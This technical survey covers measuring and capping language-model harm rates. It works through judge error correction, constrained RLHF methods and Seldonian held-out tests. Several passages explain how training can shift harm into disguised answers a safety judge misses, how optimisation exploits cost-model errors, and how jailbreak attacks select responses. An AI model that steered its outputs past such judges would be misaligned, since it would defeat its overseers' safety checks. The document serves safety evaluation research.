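So far the verdicts have been correct. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true harm rate is p, the judge flags a share

m = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (m − f)/(s − f).

With s = 90% and f = 0.5%, a measured harm rate of 1% means a true rate of 0.56%, because about half of the flagged answers are harmless. If training moves harm into forms that the judge catches only 30% of the time, the same measured 1% means a true rate of 1.7%. More samples don't remove this bias. A million answers give the measured rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, but calculating the true rate still requires the judge's sensitivity, which can't be estimated from those answers.

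| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True harm rate when the judge flags 1% | Share flagged when the true harm rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.56% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 0.84% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.80% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.40% |

A judge's sensitivity also depends on the model it scores. Suppose that before training, 2% of answers are plainly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them. Another 0.5% are harmful but disguised, and the judge catches 30% of those. Its overall sensitivity is 78%. If training removes all of the plainly harmful answers and none of the disguised ones, the same judge's sensitivity drops to 30%.

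### How often judges err

Recent audits suggest that the lower rows of the table are realistic for some kinds of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on several thousand answers to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The judges did little better than chance, although judges of this kind had agreed closely with people in earlier tests. Another judge had already flagged every answer in the set, so the audit doesn't measure how much harm judges miss overall. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which changes in tone and style alone shifted judges' verdicts.

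Two raters labelled 240 responses for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026). After settling their disagreements, they had 132 responses that were clearly safe or clearly harmful and 108 that were borderline. On the clear cases, the language model GPT-4o's labels matched the raters' 78% of the time, and those of Llama Guard, a classifier trained to detect unsafe text, matched 77% of the time. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automated judges disagreed, so error rates on ordinary responses are probably lower. If borderline responses are common, the developer's threshold for calling a response harmful can change a measured harm rate as much as the judge's mistakes do.

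A judge's accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harms such as violence. If training removes violent answers more thoroughly than bad financial advice, the judge's sensitivity measured before training will be too high for the mix of harmful answers that remains.

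### Training against the cost model

Choosing the answers that a judge scores highest makes the judge's errors more common among the chosen answers. Some of the attacks audited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* generate up to 10,000 responses and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 1,000. The audit found that much of the apparent success of attacks of this type came from such errors.

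A developer who selects for safety has the opposite problem. Suppose every answer the model might give to some prompt is harmful, and the judge misses 10% of them. If the system draws ten answers and returns the one with the safest score, there is a 65% chance that the judge misses at least one and the user gets a harmful answer rated as safe. For that prompt, selection cuts the judge's effective sensitivity from 90% to 35%.

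Training can exploit a cost model's errors in the same way, which researchers call over-optimisation. A KL penalty limits this only if the trained model stays very close to the reference model. The KL divergence between the two models is at least the divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities are the models' rates of harmful answers that the judge misses. If that rate is 0.1% for the reference model, a divergence of 0.01 between the models limits it to 0.8% for the trained model, but a divergence of 1 allows up to 22%.

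The results of Peng and colleagues are consistent with over-optimisation. They used the same cost model for training and evaluation, and also had GPT-4 judge the answers. Safe RLHF cut Alpaca's share of unsafe answers from 56% to 9.4% according to the cost model, a factor of six, but from 76% to 49% according to GPT-4, a factor of 1.6. RePO cut the share to 3.9% and 28% respectively, factors of 14 and 2.7. The comparison doesn't isolate over-optimisation, because the two judges scored different sets of prompts and the unsafe share was already higher under GPT-4 before training. Peng and colleagues take the agreement between the judges as evidence against overfitting. The agreement supports the claim that the models became safer, but not the size of the improvement.

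### Correcting the rate with human labels

If people label some of the answers that the judge has scored, the developer can estimate s and f and solve for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and add a confidence interval. With n judged answers and human labels on n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

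[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)².

Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. If a judge with s = 90% and f = 0.5% flags 1% of answers, the estimated harm rate is 0.56%. With labels on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers, that estimate has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points even with unlimited judged answers, and almost all of the error comes from uncertainty about f. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a judge that erred on 10% of one class and 30% of the other, uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true value, while corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

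Prediction-powered inference, a related method, adds the average difference between human and judge labels to the judge's rate. It fails if the labelled set has a different harm rate from the answers the developer wants to assess. Suppose half of the labelled answers are harmful because the developer sought out harmful examples. If the judge flags 45.25% of all the labelled answers, the method adds 4.75 points, which raises a judge's rate of 1% to 5.75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 0.56%, because it takes only s and f from the labelled set.

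Neither method helps if the labels come from an earlier model and training has since changed the kind of harm the model produces. For example, if s has fallen from 90% to 30%, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.56% when the true rate is 1.7%. The labelled answers therefore have to come from the trained model. If they are a random sample of its answers, prediction-powered inference is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, provided the inputs don't change after testing.

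Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the correction to test whether the true rate is below the cap. A cap of c on the true rate becomes a cap of f + (s − f)c on the flagged share, which is 1.4% in the running case. They then lower this cap to allow for sampling error in the flagged share and in both estimates of the judge's accuracy. With 100,000 judged answers and human labels on 5,000 harmless and 50 harmful ones, the developer can claim a true rate below 1% if the judge flags less than about 1.21% of the judged answers.

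Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control the error probability in finite samples, but their theorem adds a remainder of order one over the square root of each sample size. For 50 harmful answers, the remainder is of order 0.14, compared with a target error probability of 0.05. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds for such cases.

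A cruder bound avoids the approximation. False alarms can only raise the flagged share, so p is at most m/s whatever f is. If the judge catches 45 of 50 harmful answers, its sensitivity is at least 80% with 95% confidence. The true harm rate is then below 1% whenever the flagged share, plus an allowance for sampling error, is below 0.8%. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a model passes this test only if its true harm rate is below about 0.34%. The 50 harmful answers must also be a random sample of the trained model's harmful answers, and at a 1% harm rate, people would have to label about 5,000 answers to find them.

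With that many human labels, the developer may not need the judge. Under the condition Feng and colleagues derive, a judge with s = 90% and f = 0.5% reduces the variance by about a quarter compared with using the same human labels alone when the true rate is 1%, but makes the test less powerful when the true rate is 0.5%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the reduction at a true rate of 1% would be about three-quarters. Lee and colleagues make a similar comparison with seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

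## Constrained alignment of language models

Developers usually fine-tune a language model from an existing one and penalise it for diverging too far from that original. The penalty gives each multiplier a single best policy and makes finding the right multiplier an easy convex problem. Guarantees for the finished network still depend on how accurate the cost model is and how closely the network can match that policy.

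### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices, then trains the language model to give answers with higher rewards. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function.

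Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, added a constraint on harm. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The current model gives three to six answers to each prompt. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model r learns from the helpfulness rankings.
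3. A cost model g learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. If y is more harmful than y′, the loss for the pair is −ln σ(g(y) − g(y′)) − ln σ(s·g(y)) − ln σ(s′·g(y′)), where s and s′ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the model to rank answers, and the other two put the boundary between safe and harmful at a cost of zero.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise r and lower λg, with primal-dual updates to the multiplier λ.

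Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they instead required the average cost plus a constant d to be at most zero, which caps the average at −d. They describe d as a control on the probability of harmful answers, but d controls it only loosely because safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

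The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, in three rounds. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness over Alpaca-7B, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

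Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable multiplier.

Safe RLHF has empirical support, but no theorem bounds the final model's harm rate or loss. The three rounds also don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each used new prompts, labels, and reward and cost models. The cost models misclassified between 4% and 15% of test answers, depending on the round, so establishing a harm rate near 2% required human labels as well as a low average cost.

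### Reweighting the reference model

Later theory adds a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀, usually the model before this stage of training. The divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. For one prompt and a fixed λ, training then maximises

(average of r(y) − λg(y) over answers from π) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The best policy has an exact formula. Let Z be the average of exp((r(y) − λg(y))/β) over answers from the reference model, and define

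π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λg(y))/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) − λg(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The KL term is zero when π equals π_λ and positive for every other policy, so π_λ is the only maximiser. It reweights the reference model's probability of each answer according to the answer's reward and cost.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this formula to write the dual function explicitly. For a cap c on the average cost, it is

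D(λ) = λc + (average of β ln Z over prompts).

The signs are the reverse of those for losses, so the developer minimises D over λ ≥ 0. The slope of D is c minus the average cost of π_λ, which is the negative of the slack. The curvature is the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so D is convex. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the curvature is at most 1/(4β), so the slope changes smoothly.

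Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a refusal with reward 0, a careful answer with reward 0.8 and a harmful answer with reward 1. The harmful answer has cost 1, and the other two have cost 0. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the following policies.

| Policy | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.58 |
| λ = 0 | 7.5% | 74.1% | 18.4% | 0.78 |
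| λ = 1 | 8.9% | 88.1% | 3.0% | 0.73 |
| λ = 1.55 | 9.1% | 89.9% | 1.0% | 0.73 |
| λ = 2 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 0.4% | 0.73 |

Without a constraint, training nearly doubles the harm rate, because the harmful answer has the highest reward. A multiplier of λ = 1.55 brings the harm rate to exactly the 1% cap. The harm rate falls continuously as λ rises, so no two policies tie at the best multiplier, and the developer doesn't have to mix models, unlike in the earlier examples. Training with a fixed weight of 1.55 would give the same policy, so the objection that sometimes no fixed weight works doesn't apply here, although the developer still has to find the weight.

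When β is small, the policy again comes close to jumping between answers. At β = 0.01, the harm rate drops from 55% to 1% as λ rises from 0.18 to 0.23, so a small error in the multiplier has a large effect.

These results apply when the developer can choose any probability distribution over answers. Li and colleagues note that standard primal-dual methods are guaranteed to converge only under this condition. Their own method uses optimistic updates to reduce oscillation.

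### Finding the multiplier before training

The dual function depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores. The developer can therefore find the multiplier before training anything. The method that Huang and colleagues call MoCAN does this in three steps:

1. Sample answers from the reference model and score each with the reward and cost models.
2. Replace the averages in D(λ) with sample averages and minimise over λ.
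3. Train the language model once, with that multiplier held fixed.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. The preferences come from the combined score r − λg. A related method, PeCAN, replaces the reward and cost models with the log-probabilities of models already tuned for helpfulness and safety.

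Their constraint requires the trained model's average safety score, the negative of its average cost, to exceed the reference model's by a given amount. They chose this form partly because pairwise comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the cost. Adding the same amount to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't establish that an average cost is below zero or that a harm rate is below 1%. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set the zero point of the cost.

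Huang and colleagues tested MoCAN on Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each and set eight safety requirements, ranging from a permitted drop of 1.4 points in the safety score to a required gain of 5.4 points. They report that the fitted multiplier soon stabilised as they added prompts. On test prompts, the trained models' safety gains closely followed the predicted curve and nearly met the requirements. The same cost model scored the answers in fitting and testing, so this result supports the multiplier calculation but doesn't check the cost model. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-4, MoCAN had the best tradeoff between helpfulness and safety among the methods they tried.

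The stability theorem covers errors in the reward and cost models, measured by comparing pairs of answers drawn from the reference model. If the typical error in cost differences is ε_g, the resulting policy violates the constraint by at most a constant times ε_g. A similar bound in terms of the reward model's error applies to performance.

The theorem assumes that the best policy under the true costs is also feasible under the estimated costs, a step that is missing from the 2020 proof on learning with sampled constraints. Loosening the cap on estimated costs would supply the step here too, but the policy's true cost could then exceed the original cap by some amount.

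The constant in the theorem depends on coverage, meaning how well the reference model's answers represent those of the trained model. If the cost model's root-mean-square error on reference answers is ε, the error in the average cost of a policy π is at most

ε × √(average of (π(y)/π₀(y))² over answers from π₀).

The square root is about 1.2 for the 1% policy in the example above, but it can be much larger when training favours rare answers. Suppose a group of answers has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a combined score 10β above the rest. Reweighting multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so they make up 69% of the new policy's answers. A cost model that is wrong by 1 on these answers alone has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on reference answers, but a mean absolute error of 0.69 on the new policy's answers. A sample of 128 reference answers has a 1.3% chance of containing any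 of them, so the multiplier would usually be fitted without them.

A serious failure can occur even when coverage is good. Suppose half of the harmful answers in the three-answer example are disguised, and the cost model gives them a cost of zero. The developer finds a multiplier for which the estimated harm rate is 1%. Disguised answers then make up about 10% of the new policy's output, compared with 5% of the reference model's, and the true harm rate is 11%. A higher multiplier would remove only the harm that the cost model detects.

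### From the best policy to a network

The one-shot theorem describes π_λ, but the developer deploys a network that only approximates it. If the network exceeds the cap after training, a multiplier calculated in advance won't correct it.

In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose constrained alignment via iterative dualisation (CAID). CAID uses the primal-dual loop described earlier, with a full alignment run at each multiplier, and can start from the one-shot solution. They report that it significantly improved constraint satisfaction on two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

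Their theory follows the route of Chamon and colleagues from arbitrary functions to networks. They assume that every policy has a trainable network within ν of it on every prompt, both in its answer probabilities and in its divergence from the reference model. If rewards and slacks are at most M in size, the dual value for networks differs from the best value achievable by any policy by at most

(M + β + Mλ)ν,

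where λ is the larger of two best multipliers, one for the network problem and one for a tightened problem over all policies. The formula is the earlier bound on the duality gap with an extra βν for the KL penalty. It contains no sampling error, because the theorem uses exact averages over prompts and answers, and it treats the cost model as correct.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the objective and constraint errors of networks trained at the best multiplier for either problem. They conclude that dual methods find an optimal constrained policy up to the parametrisation gap.

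The identity from the previous derivation shows how large the error in the harm rate can be. At a fixed λ, some network's objective is within (M + β + Mλ)ν of the maximum. The network that training returns, if it is the best one, does at least as well. Since any shortfall equals β times the divergence from π_λ, its divergence is at most

KL ≤ (M + β + Mλ)ν/β.

In the three-answer example, with M = 1 and λ = 1.55, the divergence is at most 0.0006 when ν is 0.0001. The divergence between the two harm rates, treated as coin flips, can't be larger, so the network's harm rate is at most 1.37%. This bound holds for every network that maximises the objective at that λ, so the developer can deploy a single model. But if token errors over a long answer raise ν to 0.05, the bound rises to 16%.

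The multiplier for networks also differs from the one for unrestricted policies. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference by a quantity proportional to the square root of the ratio of ν to the dual's curvature. Low harm rates make the curvature small, because a cost that is almost always zero has little variance. In the example, the curvature is 0.02, so with ν = 0.0001 the bound allows a difference of about 0.18. Lowering the multiplier by that much would raise the harm rate of π_λ from 1% to 1.4%.

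The assumption about ν is much stronger than it looks. There are 2ᴺ policies that answer each of N prompts with a fixed yes or no, but a network stored in b bits has at most 2ᵇ settings. Each setting can match at most one of these policies, in the sense of giving the policy's answer more than half the probability on every prompt. So if N exceeds b, there is some policy for which every network is at a distance of at least 1 from it on at least one prompt, and ν is at least 1. The theorem also requires a network that is below each cap by more than Mν, which is impossible for a 1% cap when ν is at least 1.

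Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption of a small ν by citing the expressive power of large networks and the small KL divergences that developers use. The second reason better supports a weaker assumption, that some network comes close to the policies in the proof. The argument about a single λ requires only a network close to π_λ. Such a network may well exist when π_λ is near the reference model, but nobody has a method for measuring the distance in advance.

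*ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound on the duality gap to models that turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the right result. Five constraints require at least 95% of responses to pass simple checks, such as whether the format is right and the query runs. These constraints limit actual failure rates, and a program can check each response exactly, so there is no cost-model error.

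They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with three and seven billion parameters on 5,000 examples. The smaller model answered 82.0% of the Spider benchmark's development questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for their reproduction of SQL-R1, which uses a hand-designed reward. On the harder BIRD benchmark, the larger model scored 61.9%, compared with 60.9% for the reproduction and 63.1% in the original SQL-R1 results. The constrained rates improved and levelled off during training. However, training took single gradient steps, while the theorem compares exact optima. A failure cap of 5% also leaves a margin of at most 0.05, so the theorem requires ν to be below 0.05.

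### Estimating costs from comparisons

The guarantees for networks leave out sampling error. Two other papers account for it, but only for policies that can be any distribution over a finite set of answers.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid training a separate reward or cost model. DPO inverts the reweighting formula, so a model trained on helpfulness comparisons implies a reward for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. They use these rewards to express the cost difference between two answers in terms of the policy being trained, which lets them train it directly on harmlessness comparisons at the current λ.

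To update λ, the algorithm samples N answers from the current policy and asks for M yes-or-no safety labels on each. It assumes that a person labels an answer unsafe with probability σ(cost), so the share of unsafe labels gives an estimate of the cost. After K rounds, it returns a policy drawn at random from the K it has trained. With probability 1 − δ, the excess over the cap is at most the sum of four kinds of error, up to constants:

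- an optimisation error of order 1/√K,
- an error from sampling answers, of order √(ln(K/δ)/N),
- an error from sampling labels, which shrinks like 1/√M apart from a logarithm, and
- errors in the rewards and costs learned from comparisons, which depend on data coverage.

The bound on lost performance scales the errors in the costs by a limit on the multiplier, as in earlier theorems. The labels alone can be expensive, since 100 rounds with 1,000 answers per round and 100 labels per answer require ten million labels.

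The coverage term is a more serious obstacle. The theorem treats the reward and cost of each prompt–answer pair as separate unknowns, so comparing two answers provides no information about a third. For a pair that appears in no comparison, the term is at least as large as the highest possible cost. A language model almost never repeats an answer from its preference data word for word, so the bound is vacuous for nearly all the answers it generates. The error also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–answer pairs.

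Du and colleagues propose an online version that collects new comparisons during training and adds a bonus for poorly covered answers. This removes the dependence on the coverage of the original dataset. But the error shrinks roughly like the number of possible prompt–answer pairs divided by √(KN′), where N′ is the number of new comparisons per round, so the total number of comparisons would have to exceed the square of the number of pairs for the error to be small. Du and colleagues leave trainable networks for future work because the constrained problem can then be nonconvex.

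The experiments trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on that dataset and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. One version of the method kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another adjusted λ using a cost model from Safe RLHF, which added less than an hour of training. Both versions did better than all the other methods on TruthfulQA. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the final Safe RLHF model did better than both, though it needs more memory to train. The strong results with a fixed λ fit the earlier derivation, in which a fixed weight can be enough once the developer has found the right value. The fixed-λ runs don't test the theorem's guarantee for a cap, because they never adjust λ to meet one.

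Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that rewards and costs are linear in d known features of the prompt and answer. Evidence about one answer then carries over to others with similar features. They fit both functions to N comparisons and prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimated cost of every answer is within some ε₂ of the true cost. Gradient steps on the dual then give a final policy whose excess over the cap is at most

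ε₂ + LR/(T + 1),

where T is the number of steps, R is a limit on the multiplier and L is a limit on the dual's curvature. This holds for the last policy without any averaging.

A small error ε₁ in the reward reduces performance by at most ε₁²/(2β), because the objective is flat near its maximum. An error ε₂ in the cost shifts the constraint, so it reduces performance by up to Rε₂. Extra data on costs is therefore often more valuable than extra data on rewards.

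Latham and Moharrami also give a version that tightens the estimated cap by ε₂. Its final policy meets the true constraint whenever the error bounds hold, and the performance bound rises by about Rε₂. This version works if the true margin exceeds 2ε₂. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the tightened cap, it stops without returning one.

The theorem assumes that the reference model gives every possible answer a positive probability and that the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If they vary little in some direction, ε₂ is large even when the reference model covers every answer. The theorem also takes the prompt distribution as known, so it omits the error from sampling prompts, and it assumes exact averages over all answers. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge that exact averages are realistic for a short list of candidate answers but not for unrestricted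 text.

The general formula for ε₂ requires about a trillion comparisons to estimate costs to within 0.005, assuming 768 features, costs between −1 and 1, the best possible coverage and an unspecified constant set to 1. The bound also contains a factor of about e^(2B), where B limits the size of the fitted weights. B was about 116 in the paper's experiment, which makes this factor more than 10¹⁰⁰. The general bound is therefore useful mainly for showing how the errors combine. The paper also derives sharper bounds for particular policies.

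The experiment used about 74,000 training and 7,000 test comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The policy chose between the two answers in each comparison and maximised safety subject to a minimum helpfulness score of −0.6473. On the training data, the reference policy fell short of this minimum by 0.2394 and the learned policy by 0.0006. The learned policy met the minimum on the test data, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. These scores come from the fitted models, and Latham and Moharrami don't present them as evidence that the constraint holds in the population. The run also used an adaptive step size and an averaged multiplier, which the theorem doesn't cover.

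### Using the multiplier without training

A developer can also leave the language model's weights unchanged and apply the multiplier when choosing an answer. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) fit λ on a small calibration set by minimising the same one-dimensional dual. They then use r − λg as the score in existing selection methods such as Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers.

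Chittepu and colleagues state that the fitted multiplier corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem for methods that select whole answers, but they describe it as a heuristic for methods that steer each token. Best-of-N performed best among the inference-time methods they tested and came close to methods that fine-tune the model. Inference-time methods have no network to train, so the parametrisation gap disappears, but errors in the cost model remain.

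The correspondence doesn't by itself guarantee that Best-of-N meets the cap, because π_λ assigns probabilities to answers, while Best-of-N always takes the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the fitted multiplier makes that answer's weight ten times that of any other. The harm rate under π_λ is then about 1%. But Best-of-N returns the harmful answer whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 1% of the time for N = 10 and 9.5% of the time for N = 100. Drawing one of the N candidates with probability proportional to exp((r − λg)/β) avoids this problem, and the distribution of the drawn answer approaches π_λ as N grows.

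Drawing candidates this way also simplifies the statistics. If the cost is a judge's yes-or-no verdict, and the reward model and judge are fixed before calibration, then raising λ never increases the probability of choosing a harmful candidate from a given set. The values of λ are therefore ordered, like the thresholds in Neyman–Pearson classification, and choosing among them needs no union bound. The developer can calculate the average probability of a harmful choice on 1,000 random calibration prompts and pick the smallest λ that brings it to 0.34% or less. The true rate of choices the judge labels harmful is then below 1% with at least 95% confidence, regardless of the language model's size.

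Fine-tuning the network to imitate this system would lose the guarantee, because the fine-tuned network could behave differently. Its developer would need to run a new test, and a later high-confidence variant of Safe RLHF includes one.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Work | Estimated from samples | Cost-model error | Coverage | Guarantee | Covers the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
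| Dai and colleagues | Reward, cost and average cost during training | Not bounded | No formal assumption | None; experiments only | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Multiplier, from reference answers | Adds a proportional violation | Hidden in the constant | Near-feasible and near-optimal if the best policy passes the estimated constraint | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing in the theorem | Assumed to be zero | Every policy has a network within ν | Errors in value, objective and constraints vanish as ν shrinks | Yes, if training finds the best network |
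| Chen and colleagues | Nothing in the theorem | None, because a program checks the constraints | Every policy has a network within ν | Duality gap proportional to ν | Only the best achievable value |
| Du and colleagues | Rewards, costs and each policy's average cost | Enters through data coverage | Comparisons cover the answers, or the algorithm collects more | Violation shrinks with more rounds, answers, labels and comparisons | No |
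| Latham and Moharrami | Linear rewards and costs | At most ε₂ | All answers possible and all feature directions varied | Violation at most ε₂ plus optimisation error; none with tightening | No |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Multiplier, from a calibration set | Remains in full | Limited to answers the frozen model produces | Solves the constrained problem for whole answers; heuristic for tokens | No network is trained |

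## Testing the trained model on held-out data

A developer can set some data aside, train on the rest by any method, and release the model only if an upper confidence bound on its constraint cost, computed from the held-out data, is at or below the cap. The resulting guarantee depends only on this test, so it requires no theorem about training.

### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned this idea into a general framework, and a later version appeared in *Science* in 2019. They call an algorithm a Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

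Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For a harm cap, g is C(θ) − c. The condition applies to the algorithm, so its designer has to handle the statistics, and the user only has to define the behaviour to prevent and choose δ.

Seldonian algorithms usually work in four steps:

1. Split the data at random into a candidate set and a safety set.
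2. Train a candidate model on the candidate set.
3. Use the safety set to compute an upper bound U on the candidate's true cost. The bound must hold with probability 1 − δ for any model fixed in advance.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ c. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The proof starts by fixing the candidate set and, if training is random, the random seed. This fixes the candidate, and the safety set is fresh data for testing it. Returning the candidate is an error only if its true cost C(θ) is over the cap c. In that case, the algorithm returns it only when U ≤ c < C(θ), which means the bound U has failed, and that happens with probability at most δ. This holds for every candidate set and seed, so it also holds on average over them.

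The argument doesn't depend on convexity, network size or training quality. Poor training only makes "No Solution Found" more likely. The framework counts that answer as safe because it assumes the developer can keep using an existing system, but that system may itself be over the cap.

Thomas and colleagues tested the Seldonian framework on grade predictions for 43,303 university students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In simulations of insulin treatment, a standard algorithm often chose policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a policy in 200 trials.

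### How often a safe model passes

The framework limits how often a model that violates the constraint passes, but a model that satisfies it may also fail. The table gives the probability of passing a test for a 1% cap at 95% confidence, using exact binomial bounds.

| True harm rate | 1,000 answers (at most 4 harmful) | 3,000 answers (at most 20 harmful) | 10,000 answers (at most 83 harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
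| 0.2% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8% | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| 1.0% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

The developer should therefore train for a harm rate below the cap. For the earlier pair of assistants, where lowering the harm rate by one unit raises the loss by 7.5 units, aiming for 0.5% raises the loss by about 0.04. Aiming for 0.8% raises it by 0.015, but the developer then needs about 19,000 test answers for a 90% chance of passing.

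The failure probability δ bounds the chance that an unsafe model passes the test, but the share of released models that are unsafe can be higher than δ. Suppose 90% of a developer's candidate models have a harm rate just above the 1% cap and the other 10% have a rate of 0.5%. With 1,000 test answers, about 3% of the unsafe candidates and 44% of the safe ones pass, so 37% of the released models are over the cap.

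With several caps, the developer can release the model only if it passes a separate test for each cap, each at level δ. This needs no union bound, because a model that breaks a cap must pass the test for that cap to be released. For the 100 language groups considered earlier, 299 harmless answers per group are enough, instead of the 757 that the union bound requires. But even a good model, with a harm rate of 0.05% in every group, would pass all 100 of these strict tests only about three times in ten million. With 1,000 answers per group and up to four harmful ones allowed, it would pass all 100 tests 98% of the time.

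A published test can find no failures and still be too small to show that a model meets a 1% cap on its failure rate. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 1.5%. Certifying a rate below 1% at the same confidence level would have taken 99 more attempts, all unsuccessful.

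### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint so that it is more likely to pass:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ.

Here τ is the cap on the average cost, and K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n, where B is the batch size, n is the size of the safety set, and t and t′ are quantiles of Student's t distribution. Both quantiles are about 1.3 for the paper's δ of 0.1. The factors 4 and 2 came from experiments.

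The HC-RLHF experiments used four processors, each handling 32 answers at a time. If a batch consists of all 128 answers, K is about 0.5 for the safety set of 4,000, so the average cost during training must be half a standard deviation below the cap. The final test requires a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. HC-RLHF therefore trains under a much tighter cap than Safe RLHF, which could explain much of the difference between their results.

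The final test uses a bound based on Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This approximation is reasonable for 4,000 cost scores but can fail for a rare yes-or-no harm. With 300 answers and a 1% cap at 95% confidence, the t-test allows one harmful answer, and a model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes 20% of the time instead of 5%. An exact binomial bound avoids this error.

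The threshold also lacks a clear meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons between answers, without Safe RLHF's safety labels, so an average cost below zero doesn't establish that the answers are safe. The printed algorithm compares the upper bound with zero, but the proof requires comparing it with τ. If τ were −12, the printed test could pass a model with an average cost of −1.

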